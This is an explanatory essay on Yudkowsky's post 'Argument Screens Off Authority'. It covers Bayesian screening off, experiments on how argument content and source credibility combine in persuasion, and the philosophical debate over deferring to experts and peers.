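# "Argument Screens Off Authority" and the weight of credentials in disputes about AI risk

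## What the 2007 post argues

"Argument Screens Off Authority" is a short essay on expertise and probability by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence. He published it on 14 December 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. It later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of that blog, and is also online at Read the Sequences as a chapter in an edition of his collected essays. Yudkowsky argues that a listener who knows and understands the whole of someone's argument has very little left to learn from that person's credentials.

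"Authority" here means expertise and the reputation that goes with it, not the power to command. Everyone relies on it. A patient who cannot read a scan, for example, is right to take the radiologist's word. Yet logic textbooks have long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, and a professor's endorsement does not make a proof any more valid. This tension is awkward in disputes about AI risk, the chance that advanced AI does catastrophic harm, because eminent people disagree and some of the best-known arguments come from people with no degree in the subject. The essay never mentions AI, and its examples are rocks, physics, dice and a garden sprinkler.

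### Four speakers and one listener

In Yudkowsky's scenarios, a man called Arthur hears two equally counterintuitive statements about rocks, both given without reasons, and judges them by who is speaking. He assigns a 90% probability to the statement from Barry, a famous geologist, and 10% to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes.

David and Ernie, whose backgrounds Arthur does not know, then each make a statement about physics. David gives detailed reasons with references, while Ernie's explanation involves several leaps of faith. Each says his explanation is the best he could give anyone, not only Arthur. Arthur judges David's statement 90% probable and Ernie's 10%.

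Up to this point, a difference in authority and a difference in argument have had the same effect on whom to believe. Yudkowsky then adds the missing information to each case. Barry and Charles both give full technical arguments of equal quality, and Arthur looks up their references and finds that they hold. David and Ernie turn out to have about the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns. Barry's advantage over Charles nearly disappears, while David's advantage over Ernie stays about as large as it was.

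Arthur's percentages are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that Bayesian epistemologists study the norms for credences, including how they ought to change as evidence comes in. On the standard account, someone who learns a fact E changes their credence in a hypothesis H to P(H | E), the probability of H given E, which equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Famous geologists seldom say false things about rocks, so Barry's word is evidence about rocks in the same sense that David's derivation is evidence about physics. Since both moved Arthur to 90%, it is puzzling that one of them should count for less when the other arrives.

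### The sprinkler and the dice

Yudkowsky's answer starts with the seemingly easy problem of how confident Arthur should be in a hypothesis after learning two facts. One fact alone would make him 90% confident, and the other alone would make him 9% confident.

In the essay's example, the hypothesis is that the sidewalk is slippery. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the sidewalk is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops, so the probability of a slippery sidewalk is 90% when the sprinkler is on. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so given only that it is night, the probability is a tenth of 90%, or 9%. Given that it is night and the sprinkler is on, the probability is still 90%. Knowing that it is night adds nothing because it only helps predict whether the sprinkler is on, which Arthur already knows.

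The figures 90% and 9% are also consistent with other answers. In a different garden, a tenth of the sprinkler's running time might fall at night, when someone turns it away from the sidewalk. By day it always wets the sidewalk. Dew makes the sidewalk slippery for 9% of the night, but never while the sprinkler is running. The probability that the sidewalk is slippery is again 90% given that the sprinkler is on and 9% given that it is night, but it is zero given both. If instead the two facts were related only through the hypothesis, and the starting credence were 50%, the same figures would combine to about 47%. Arthur doesn't know how the facts depend on each other, and he can't work it out from the two percentages.

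Extra knowledge can also have the opposite effect from the one in the sprinkler example, making a useless fact informative. Suppose someone rolls two dice. If Arthur learns only that the first die shows 6, or only that the sum is 7, every face of the second die remains equally likely. If he learns both, he knows the second die must show 1.

### From the sidewalk to the expert

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in a 1956 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). C screens off A from E when P(E | A and C) = P(E | C), so that anyone who already knows C learns nothing more about E from A. Reichenbach saw that this typically happens in two kinds of causal structure. In a chain, A causes C and C causes E, and A affects E only through C. Night, sprinkler and slippery sidewalk form such a chain. In a common-cause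 structure, C causes both A and E. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings on a storm, so a forecaster who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

A rule called d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional") lets a reader find such cases in a causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) gives the procedure. The reader traces every path between two facts, ignoring which way the arrows point. A known fact in the middle of a path blocks it, unless two arrows meet head to head there. A fact where arrows meet this way is called a collider. The sum of two dice is a collider, since both dice cause it. A collider blocks the path until someone learns its value, or the value of something it causes. If every path is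 blocked, neither fact is informative about the other.

For experts, Yudkowsky draws a chain:

truth → argument goodness → expert belief

A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts notice those arguments and come to believe the claim. ("In theory!" he adds.) Someone who knows only what the expert believes reasons backwards along the arrows. The belief suggests that good evidence exists, even if the listener has no idea what it is, and the existence of good evidence suggests that the claim is true. Once the listener knows the state of the argument itself, the middle of the chain is fixed and the path is blocked:

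P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equality follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the left-hand side as P(truth | argument) × P(expert | argument, truth) / P(expert | argument). In the chain, truth affects the expert's belief only through the argument, so the last two probabilities are equal and cancel.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the effect runs in only one direction. Suppose Arthur initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and that 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims have a good argument behind them. Barry has a 90% chance of asserting a claim if there is a good argument for it and a 10% chance if there is not. Charles asserts claims at random.

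| What Arthur knows | His credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Charles asserts it | 50% |
| Barry asserts it | 74% |
| The argument is good | 80% |
| The argument is good, and Charles asserts it | 80% |
| The argument is good, and Barry asserts it | 80% |
| The argument is poor, and Barry asserts it | 20% |

After hearing Barry's bare assertion, Arthur still has good reason to ask for the argument, because judging it will move his estimate from 74% up to 80% or down to 20%. Once he has judged the argument, he has no reason to ask who made it. Credentials here represent how strongly a speaker's belief is linked to the argument. The link is strong for Barry and absent for Charles, but a listener who can inspect the argument directly doesn't need it.

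The chain has no arrow from the speaker to the argument, which matters because a practised debater can make a weak case look strong. If Arthur can judge only how good an argument looks, then the truth of the claim and the skill of the speaker both cause what he sees, as in the dice example. He should then be less impressed by a polished case from a brilliant advocate than by the same case from Charles, because the advocate's skill explains some of the polish. The equality holds only if "argument goodness" means how well the evidence and the steps really support the claim, and if the listener can judge that.

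In a companion post, "Hug the Query", Yudkowsky extends the chain and advises looking for evidence as close to the question as possible. On authority alone, the physicist Lord Kelvin would be more credible about flight than the Wright brothers, who made bicycles. The Engines of Our Ingenuity quotes Kelvin as having "not a molecule of faith" in flight. Someone who can follow the Wrights' calculations has less need to compare reputations, and hardly needs the calculations after watching the aeroplane fly.

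### Conditions and concessions

For both pairs of speakers, Yudkowsky sets the condition that Arthur can follow the argument. Technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a listener without the background, and whether that listener should believe them depends a great deal on who is making them. Yudkowsky gives no formula for a listener who only partly understands.

The references also have to support the argument. Arthur looks them up, a detail that is easy to miss in the story even though checking references is laborious in practice. Relying on a citation that nobody has checked is another appeal to authority, that of whoever wrote the cited work.

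The most demanding requirement is that the argument be the speaker's best and complete case. Yudkowsky says Ernie's case must include every inferential step he took and all the support he relied on, including any authorities he listened to. In the diagram, everything that moved the expert stands between the truth and the expert's belief, but Arthur hears only what the expert chose to tell him. The path is blocked only if the two are the same. An eminent physicist who gives a weak two-minute explanation at dinner may well have a better one, and in that case the physicist's eminence is still informative. People rarely set out their whole case, even in print, so strict screening off is rarer than the essay's tidy scenarios suggest.

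Yudkowsky also grants that, in practice, reliance on authority never fully disappears. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener can't learn what a speaker missed by hearing the evidence the speaker considered. In the diagram, this amounts to a second path from truth to expert belief, through facts nobody mentioned in the conversation.

How much Barry's knowledge of the literature should matter depends on the case. Suppose a good argument leaves Arthur 80% confident in a claim, and Barry, who knows the literature, would still believe it with probability 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. Barry's continued belief should then raise Arthur's confidence to about 86%. But if Barry would almost always have come across the refutation of a false claim, so that the 60% drops to 10%, Arthur's confidence should rise to 97%. Yudkowsky calls the remaining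 strength of authority slight. It often is, but that is a judgement about particular fields and arguments and does not follow from the probability theory.

Yudkowsky also concedes that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and that judging whether a step is strong may take intuitions that a listener cannot reproduce without the same thirty years of experience. (Philosophers who defend deferring to experts emphasize this point.) His example is E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote extensively on Bayesian probability. If Jaynes and Yudkowsky make the identical statement on that subject, Yudkowsky thinks a listener should give slightly more credence to Jaynes, whose fifty additional years of experience ought to count for something. This advantage holds only when all else is equal, and a stronger argument can easily overwhelm it. Yudkowsky mentions that he has a minor erratum in one of Jaynes's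 books, "because algebra trumps authority."

Yudkowsky therefore defends a much weaker claim than the title, which taken literally means that credentials are worth nothing once an argument has been presented. He argues that they add little for a listener who can follow the argument, has checked its sources and has heard the speaker's whole case. Even this listener should make a small allowance for what the expert knows and has not mentioned. Expert opinion is still good evidence in his diagram, and for anyone who cannot inspect the argument it may be the best evidence available.

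A reader who has worked through a chemist's complete derivation and confirmed an error in it has grounds to disbelieve the chemist, whatever prizes the chemist has won. But if a reader has seen only one sentence from the chemist in a newspaper and one from a critic with no training in chemistry, the reader has seen no argument that could screen off the chemist's authority. By the essay's reasoning, that reader has good reason to side with the chemist.

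## Models and experiments on how argument and source combine

Most people who hear an argument have followed most of it and think it looks right. This puts them between the reader who has confirmed an error in a derivation and the reader who has seen one sentence in a newspaper. Yudkowsky's equality doesn't cover them, because it is exact only if Arthur observes the argument's true quality and the expert knows nothing else that bears on the claim. When either condition fails, the expert's opinion regains some weight.

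### A listener who sometimes misjudges arguments

The illustrative numbers here come from the earlier example of Arthur and Barry the geologist. Arthur starts out 50% confident in the claim. A sound argument exists for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Barry believes the claim 90% of the time if the argument is sound and 10% of the time if it isn't. If Arthur knows for certain whether the argument is sound, he ends up 80% confident in the claim if it is and 20% confident if it isn't, whatever Barry believes.

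Now suppose Arthur can judge the argument only by how it looks to him. He calls 70% of sound arguments good, but also 30% of unsound ones. Sound and unsound arguments were equally likely beforehand, so after he calls this one good, the probability that it is sound is 0.7. His credence in the claim is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

He then learns that Barry has read the same argument and doesn't believe the claim. Barry's disbelief is nine times as likely if the argument is unsound, so the odds of soundness drop from 7:3 to 7:27, or about 21%. Arthur's credence becomes 0.206 × 0.8 + 0.794 × 0.2 = 0.32. He has gone from leaning towards the claim to leaning against it without hearing any new reasons, and he is right to do so because Barry is a much better judge than he is.

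A more skilled Arthur, who calls 99% of sound arguments good and only 1% of unsound ones, starts with a credence of 0.79. Barry's disbelief cuts Arthur's odds that the argument is sound from 99:1 to 11:1, but lowers his credence only to 0.75. So how far an argument screens off authority depends on how well the listener can tell good arguments from bad.

Barry's opinion is also evidence only to the extent that he formed it by examining the argument. Suppose there is a 25% chance that he examined it, and that otherwise he disbelieves the claim 90% of the time whether or not the argument is sound. He would then disbelieve with probability 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70 if the argument were sound, and 0.90 if it were not. These probabilities are close, so his disbelief is weak evidence against the argument. The less skilled Arthur's odds of soundness go from 7:3 to 49:27, and his credence falls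 from 0.62 to 0.59.

| Share of sound / unsound arguments Arthur calls good | Did Barry examine the argument? | Arthur's credence before hearing from Barry | After learning that Barry disbelieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| 99% / 1% | Yes | 79% | 75% |
| 90% / 10% | Yes | 74% | 50% |
| 70% / 30% | Yes | 62% | 32% |
| 70% / 30% | 25% chance | 62% | 59% |

The calculation assumes that Arthur and Barry make their mistakes independently. If they tend to fall for the same misleading step, Barry's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In practice, Arthur also has to know which row he is in. One reader of the post commented that people are often bad at telling whether they know enough to follow a technical argument completely. If Arthur belongs in the 70% row but places himself in the 99% row, he will stop at 75% when he should go down to 32%.

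### Counterevidence that only the expert knows

The second condition can fail even for a listener with perfect judgement, because of the second path that unmentioned counterevidence adds to the diagram:

truth → argument goodness → expert belief

truth → other evidence → expert belief

Knowing the argument blocks the upper path and leaves the lower one open. Suppose that half of all false claims have a refutation somewhere in the specialist literature, and that no true claim does. Barry knows every such refutation and rejects the claim if there is one; otherwise he goes by the argument, as before. Arthur has established that the argument is sound and stands at 80%. Barry would then disbelieve a true claim 10% of the time and a false one 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). If he does disbelieve it, Arthur's credence should fall to

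0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.42

The argument is as good as it was. But its quality can't easily explain Barry's disbelief, so something else probably does, and the chance that there is a refutation Arthur hasn't heard rises from 10% to 53%.

The obvious next step is for Arthur to ask Barry for the refutation. If Barry produces it, it becomes part of the argument and Arthur can judge it for himself. If Barry has every reason to produce one and can't, the lower path probably carries very little information.

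### Objections from the post's first readers

The economist Robin Hanson, who ran Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, objected in the comments that full technical cases, given to an audience able to follow them, exist in only a few fields. Even when people seem to be giving one, he wrote, the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was "surely true". He replied that people by default give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and that experts follow the herd and overlook errors in mathematics. He granted that it would be a mistake to believe a nonexpert's plausible words over mathematics one can't understand, but as a general rule he thought it wiser to rely harder on argument wherever possible. Another commenter disputed the premise, saying that people sometimes attend too much to authority and sometimes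 too little, with no clear bias overall.

Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had used "argument goodness" for two things, the reasons that moved the expert and the reasons the expert gives to Arthur. The complaint is correct, and it restates Hanson's point as a criticism of the diagram. When the two sets of reasons differ, the effect is the same as in the 70% row of the table. Arthur may judge everything he hears correctly and still have only an imprecise idea of the reasons that moved the expert.

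One commenter thought the argument could be reversed, so that authority screens off evidence. This is true for speakers who settle on a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards. In a causal diagram of their reasoning, the belief produces the stated argument. If Arthur already knows what such a person believes and can't check the steps himself, hearing the argument tells him nothing more. Yudkowsky's asymmetry holds only when the experts' beliefs follow from the evidence and the listener can check it.

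### When the listener takes the evidence on trust

Psychologists have studied a more ordinary situation, in which a listener hears about evidence and has no means of looking it up. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model it with three variables: whether the hypothesis is true (H), whether the source is reliable (Rel), and the report the source gives (ERep). Arrows run to the report from both of the others:

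hypothesis → report ← source reliability

To find how likely the report is if the hypothesis is true, the listener averages over the possibilities for the source:

P(ERep | H) = P(ERep | H, Rel) × P(Rel) + P(ERep | H, not Rel) × P(not Rel)

A matching sum gives the probability of the report if the hypothesis is false, and the ratio of the two sums determines how far belief should move. Each sum multiplies a term for the source by a term for the content, so the value of better evidence depends on who reports it. This also puts a ceiling on belief. Suppose a listener gives the hypothesis a 50% chance at first and thinks the source is 60% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source would give the report half the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. The first column below describes evidence of increasing strength, and the formula gives the percentages in the other two.

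| How often a reliable source would give this report if the claim is true / false | Credence if the source is certainly reliable | Credence if the source is 60% likely to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 40% | 69% | 63% |
| 99% / 10% | 91% | 75% |
| 99% / 1% | 99% | 79% |
| 100% / 0% | 100% | 80% |

However impressive the reported evidence becomes, the doubtful source can't take this listener past 80%.

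In this model, the source keeps its influence however good the argument is, because the listener has only the source's word that the evidence exists. In Yudkowsky's example, Arthur looked up Charles's references and found that they held. The apparent contradiction disappears if the evidence gets its own node between the hypothesis and the report, because a listener who inspects the evidence directly no longer needs to consider the reporter's reliability.

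The content of a message also affects trust in its source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018) describes how implausible messages lower trust in whoever sends them. The same formula gives this result. If a listener starts with 5% credence in a claim and the source reports conclusive evidence for it, belief in the claim rises to only 17%, and belief that the source is reliable falls from 60% to 13%. A stranger who announces a surprising conclusion therefore loses credibility before anyone has looked at the reasons.

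### Drug trials and energy drinks

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in roughly this way. In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form psychology students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty, in different versions, found no side effects. Dave read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The other topics were a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console and whether a shop had a certain dress. Each student saw every topic once, each time with a different combination of source and evidence, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be.

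Both factors had a clear effect, but the source mattered more. The published statistics imply that it accounted for about 39% of the variation left over once the other effects are set aside, compared with 21% for the amount of evidence. The two also interacted, with fifty experiments in *Science* earning especially high ratings. The model predicts this interaction, but it was small, at about 2%, and other rules for combining source and content would produce something similar on a scale with fixed ends. The students had no way to check that the fifty experiments had taken place, and an anonymous circular is weak evidence that they had, so the size of the source effect does not show that the students were too impressed by a famous journal.

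In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would raise their energy levels, first after reading only a slogan and again after reading a longer message. The strong version of the message cited ingredients and laboratory tests on athletes, the middling one relied on endorsements from sportspeople, and the very weak one was about bubbles and the sound of the name. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or the same kind of spam email.

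The source made a statistically significant difference only for the middling message, which moved belief about 1.8 points further on the 11-point scale when it came from the watchdog. (The point differences here are calculated from the published test statistics.) The experiment can't show that the strong message screened off its source, making the source irrelevant, because each combination had only 20 people. That puts a margin of error of about one point either way on every comparison between the sources. For the very weak message, the watchdog's advantage was about 0.9 points, so the true effect could be nearly two points or nothing at all. For the strong message, the spam email did better by about 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. If students did ignore the source of the strong message, they made a mistake, because the email was their only evidence for the laboratory tests it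 described.

The printed figures also seem to contain an error. In a design with equal groups, the separate source comparisons must add up to the overall source effect plus the interaction. They imply an F statistic of about 6.2 for the interaction, but the paper prints 16.16. The interaction is still significant at the lower value, but much less striking.

### Having a stake in the answer

Older research treats argument and source as alternatives and examines when people rely on each. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students heard that the change might come the following year, and half that it would be ten years away. The proposal supposedly came from either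 a class at a local high school or a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. It contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones.

The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale. A comparison group that heard no message averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might come | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, nonexpert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, nonexpert source |
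|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source. Those who would have left long before any exam responded mainly to the source, and found weak arguments from the commission more persuasive than strong ones from the high school. Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern when she varied the number of arguments and how likeable the speaker was. Petty and colleagues pointed out that a listener can count arguments without thinking about them, so they held the number constant and varied the quality.

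The top row is the closest any of these experiments comes to Yudkowsky's Arthur, but the resemblance is limited. The "strong" arguments were those that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in other students, so the experiment measured how convincing they seemed, with no independent test of whether they were sound. The topic was also easy enough for any student to follow. A personal stake gives people a reason to examine an argument but not the training to do it well. A patient with a rare disease, for example, has a strong motive to assess a treatment she may be unable to judge. The evidence for the shift away from the source is also weak, because the interaction between involvement and expertise only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

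The result was more lopsided in a check on the experiment's design, which asked students how qualified the author was. The quality of the argument affected their ratings more than the commission and the Princeton professorship did. Students rated the expert source 6.8 out of 11 and the nonexpert 5.7, while those who heard strong arguments rated the author 7.6 and those who heard weak ones 4.9.

Hahn's results don't fit well with the idea of two separate routes. The students had little at stake in an imaginary energy drink, so on that idea they should have relied mainly on the source, but they also used the content. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* argues from this that source and content combine even within ordinary analytic reasoning.

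### Likeability, bias and the size of the effect

Some features of a source sway people without bearing on whether it is right. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, participants rated the persuasiveness of expert evidence. Likeable experts scored 84.5 with high-quality evidence and 62.7 with low-quality evidence, while dislikeable experts scored 72.8 and 47.9. Quality mattered more, but likeability added a similar amount at both quality levels, with no interaction between the two. Likeability is at best weak evidence of accuracy, so it should have had almost no effect when the expert's evidence was good.

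Bias can cancel a source's expertise. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, argue that earlier models of reliability handle politicians badly. If a politician has repeatedly defended their own party's failed policies, those models treat them as unreliable and predict that they will also be wrong about the party's successful policies. But the politician will praise those too. In the new model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial nonexpert answers at random, and a biased source says whatever suits its side. In two studies, participants revised their beliefs about fictional government policies, and their views of the source, broadly as the model predicted.

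The direction of the bias matters a great deal. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, then hears it from a perfectly informed expert who has an even chance of being biased. If the bias would favour the claim, the listener's confidence should rise only to 67%. If the bias would go against the claim, the listener can be certain the claim is true, because a biased expert would have denied it.

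Yudkowsky told Hanson that people generally defer too much, and these findings don't settle whether he was right. Average effects offer his view little support. *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites* (Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy, 2020) cites a 1993 meta-analysis by Wilson and Sherrell in which the source accounted for only 4.5% of explained variance, though many of its studies varied things like the speaker's sex or looks. The paper also describes experiments in which accusing scientists of misconduct or a conflict of interest shifted opinion as much as attacking their data did. That can be reasonable, because readers who can't inspect the data rely on the scientists to have reported it honestly.

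In the most recent evidence, people on social media seem to defer very little to experts. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, reviewed 25 studies of online health claims and found experts only marginally more persuasive than nonexperts. The evidence on whether people are more willing to share experts' posts was mixed. In one of the reviewed studies, by Heiss and colleagues, viewers of a TikTok video about depression found a self-identified clinical psychologist less credible than a speaker in casual clothes in a bedroom. Some of this may be sensible because, as Simmonds and colleagues note, patients can know things about living with an illness that their doctors do not.

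## The case for deferring to experts, and the replies

The view that calls for the most deference to experts is a strong form of epistemic modesty. On this view, a person's credence in almost any claim should follow the credences of peers and experts, and the person's own opinion should count for no more than one peer's. An amateur who studies an argument and finds it convincing would therefore learn only that it convinces one more amateur.

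Yudkowsky holds that someone who has examined an argument well learns almost nothing more from an expert's opinion of it. According to the modest view, their own examination adds almost nothing to what they can learn from the expert's opinion.

### Two peers and a tree

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about whether a particular tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still gives it a probability of 0.8, and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider who knows only that the two are equally reliable has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. Over thousands of such trees, he would do better this way than by always leaning towards one of them. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, and his opinion isn't more accurate just because it is his. He should therefore move to 0.6 too, and so should Beatrice.

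Adam might object that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Defenders of epistemic modesty would reply that his credence of 0.8 already takes the leaves into account. A credence sums up its holder's reasons, so if Adam takes the average and then raises it because the leaves look right to him, he counts them twice.

The midpoint makes sense only because the two have pooled their evidence. Suppose two doctors are each 50% confident in a diagnosis, and independent tests raise each of them to 80%. Each test multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, far above the average of 80%. Averaging helps cancel errors in how people read the same evidence, and it works better in larger groups. If the errors are independent, the average of a hundred peers' estimates is typically about a tenth as far from the truth as one peer's.

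Experts are more reliable than peers, and defenders of modesty compare the reader to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial. In this analogy, the expert's opinion screens off the reader's own assessment, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's screening.

The comparison is persuasive largely because one instrument is far more accurate than the other. When two instruments have independent errors and no bias, the best combined estimate gives the worse one a weight of 1/(1 + k²), where k is the ratio of its typical error to the better one's. A reader whose errors are ten times the expert's should get a weight of about 1%, but one whose errors are only twice as large should get 20%. A less accurate reader's opinion therefore still has some value, unless the expert has already considered everything the reader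 has seen and weighed it properly. That condition mirrors Yudkowsky's requirement that the listener have heard everything that moved the expert.

Experts often know relevant things that an outsider doesn't. A student in an introductory economics course may learn what looks like a conclusive argument against the minimum wage: if the law sets pay above what a worker's labour is worth to a firm, the firm will dismiss the worker, and both will be worse off. Yet when a poll asked 38 economic experts in the United States, they were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment, and on balance they leaned in favour of having one. All of them knew the introductory argument. The most likely explanation is that they also knew other things that the student didn't.

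The student may have followed every step correctly and still have misjudged how much the argument proves. Yudkowsky could accept this, since the student has heard only part of the case. But the example suggests that his conditions fail most easily when an argument is short, clear and apparently decisive, which is when a reader feels the least need for an expert. Someone who believes they have a new argument can at least test it by showing it to experts. If the experts have heard it before and are unmoved, then on the modest view that person should become less impressed by the argument.

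### Which one screens the other

The philosopher Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, sets out both directions formally. Suppose a rational person has evidence E, which bears on a claim p, and judges on that basis that p is true. Call the fact that she made this judgement J. Other people could reasonably treat J as evidence for p. But she reached J by way of E, so it seems wrong for her to count both. There are two ways to avoid this:

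- **Evidence screens judgments:** once she has E, J adds nothing, so P(p | E and J) = P(p | E).
- **Judgments screen evidence:** once she has J, E adds nothing, so P(p | E and J) = P(p | J).

(Weatherson prefers not to assume that evidence is always a matter of probabilities.) Either principle prevents double counting. The modest argument about Adam's leaves therefore proves less than it seems to, because Adam could equally well keep the leaves and ignore that he is at 0.8.

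Weatherson argues that the equal-weight view of disagreement, which the philosopher Adam Elga defends, depends on the second principle. This view says that someone who disagrees with a peer should give both opinions the same weight. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. They are usually equally good at the arithmetic, but one gets $42 each and the other gets $45. On the equal-weight view, each should think the two answers are about equally likely to be right.

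If the bill was $70, though, half of it is $35, the tip adds $7, and the answer is $42. The friend who got this right might reason that the other has plainly made a mistake and is less reliable tonight than usual. Elga rules this out, saying that people should judge how likely they are to be right in a disagreement as they would have before thinking the question through. Weatherson sees no good way to forbid the friend's reasoning unless the judgement "$42" has replaced the arithmetic that led to it, because otherwise the friend can still appeal to that arithmetic.

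One of Weatherson's two objections to that principle involves Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for twelve hours. Doctors that far into a shift are typically too cautious. Helen is not, but she has no reason to think she is an exception. She concludes that a patient in discomfort probably needs 100 micrograms of a certain drug, though tests could rule out conditions in which that dose would be harmful. At the start of a shift she would order the tests. If her judgement screens off the medical evidence, she should now correct that judgement for the usual excess of caution and prescribe the drug at once, which Weatherson considers terrible medical practice.

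Helen's case is less damaging than he suggests. He has argued that a doctor's duty to avoid harm can require more caution than the doctor's beliefs alone justify. That duty could explain why Helen should order the tests even if her judgement does screen the evidence.

His other objection is stronger. If J replaces E, Helen can make a new judgement from J, and the fact that she has made it should then replace J. The process never ends and leaves her with no evidence. A defender could say that a rational person makes only judgements that survive this kind of reflection. Weatherson's counterexample is a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident, so that when his confidence is x, the right credence is x + sin(2πx)/50. At 0.75 he should correct himself to 0.73, and if he treats that as a fresh judgement, he should correct it to 0.71. Only 0, ½ and 1 need no correction. Yet if he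 knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win, he should clearly end up between ½ and 1.

A defender could instead stop after the first judgement, but it is hard to justify stopping there. Elga makes a similar exception, holding that people should partly defer to their peers about ordinary facts, but not about how to respond to disagreement. Weatherson thinks this is backwards, because someone who knows that a basket holds two apples and two oranges has much stronger grounds for insisting that it holds four pieces of fruit than for insisting on a contested philosophical theory. Strong modesty faces the same problem, because most epistemologists reject it and a modest person should apparently defer to them. Its defenders exempt modesty from its own rule. They admit this is inelegant, but point out that many theories of uncertainty go wrong when applied to themselves.

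Weatherson's argument is about a person's own judgement, and only part of it applies to experts. Deferring to a geologist, whose opinion may reflect facts the listener has never heard, creates no regress. Rejecting one of the two principles also doesn't establish the other, since E and J might both count for something. The part that does apply is that people keep their evidence when they learn what someone else thinks of it. To show that a reader's own assessment is worthless, a defender of modesty has to show that the expert's opinion already takes into account everything in that assessment.

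### Counting both the evidence and the opinions

Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* defends the Total Evidence View, which holds that both the original evidence and the peers' opinions count. Kelly imagines two peers with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2, where 0.2 is the reasonable response. The equal-weight view moves both to 0.5, regardless of what the evidence supports.

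The result is stranger when the peers make similar mistakes. Suppose the evidence warrants 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare notes and settle on 0.8. On the equal-weight view, both are now perfectly reasonable, even though they have only averaged two badly supported opinions.

Kelly also asks why opinions should be treated differently from other evidence. If a machine and a forecaster each predict rain correctly 70% of the time, it would be odd for the forecaster's opinion to override all the other evidence about tomorrow's weather while the machine's reading counted as only one more piece of it.

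Even a person who is right can't ignore everyone else. Kelly gives the example of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. She shows it to a colleague, who studies it carefully and rejects it. Other colleagues independently do the same, until the whole profession has rejected it. Kelly thinks she should lose confidence even though the proof is valid, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes and that her colleagues would respond this way if she had made one. With one dissenter, the proof should still weigh heavily. As the number of independent dissenters grows, their opinions eventually far outweigh it, and the Total Evidence View leads to nearly the same conclusion as the equal-weight view.

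A defender of modesty can object that this is hard to follow in practice. Kelly says the peer who read the evidence correctly should change their view less than the one who misread it, but each believes they read it correctly. Kelly answers that people can judge the quality of their own reasoning, though imperfectly. That is plausible for a short sum, but much less so for a long argument in an unfamiliar field. His view still seems the better account of what the evidence supports, and it explains why "algebra trumps authority" is good advice for someone who disagrees with one eminent physicist but risky for someone who disagrees with every physicist who has checked the algebra.

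### How a novice can find the experts

Relying on an argument takes some ability to judge it, and deferring takes some ability to tell who the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the specialist field and the novice can't establish whether it is true. Some esoteric statements are unintelligible to the novice, while others are easy to understand but impossible for the novice to assess, such as a claim that a certain statistical correction is standard practice. The second kind is more dangerous, because a novice can understand every sentence of an argument made of such statements and mistake that for having checked it. In the earlier calculations, readers who overrate their own judgement in this way give the expert's dissent far too little weight.

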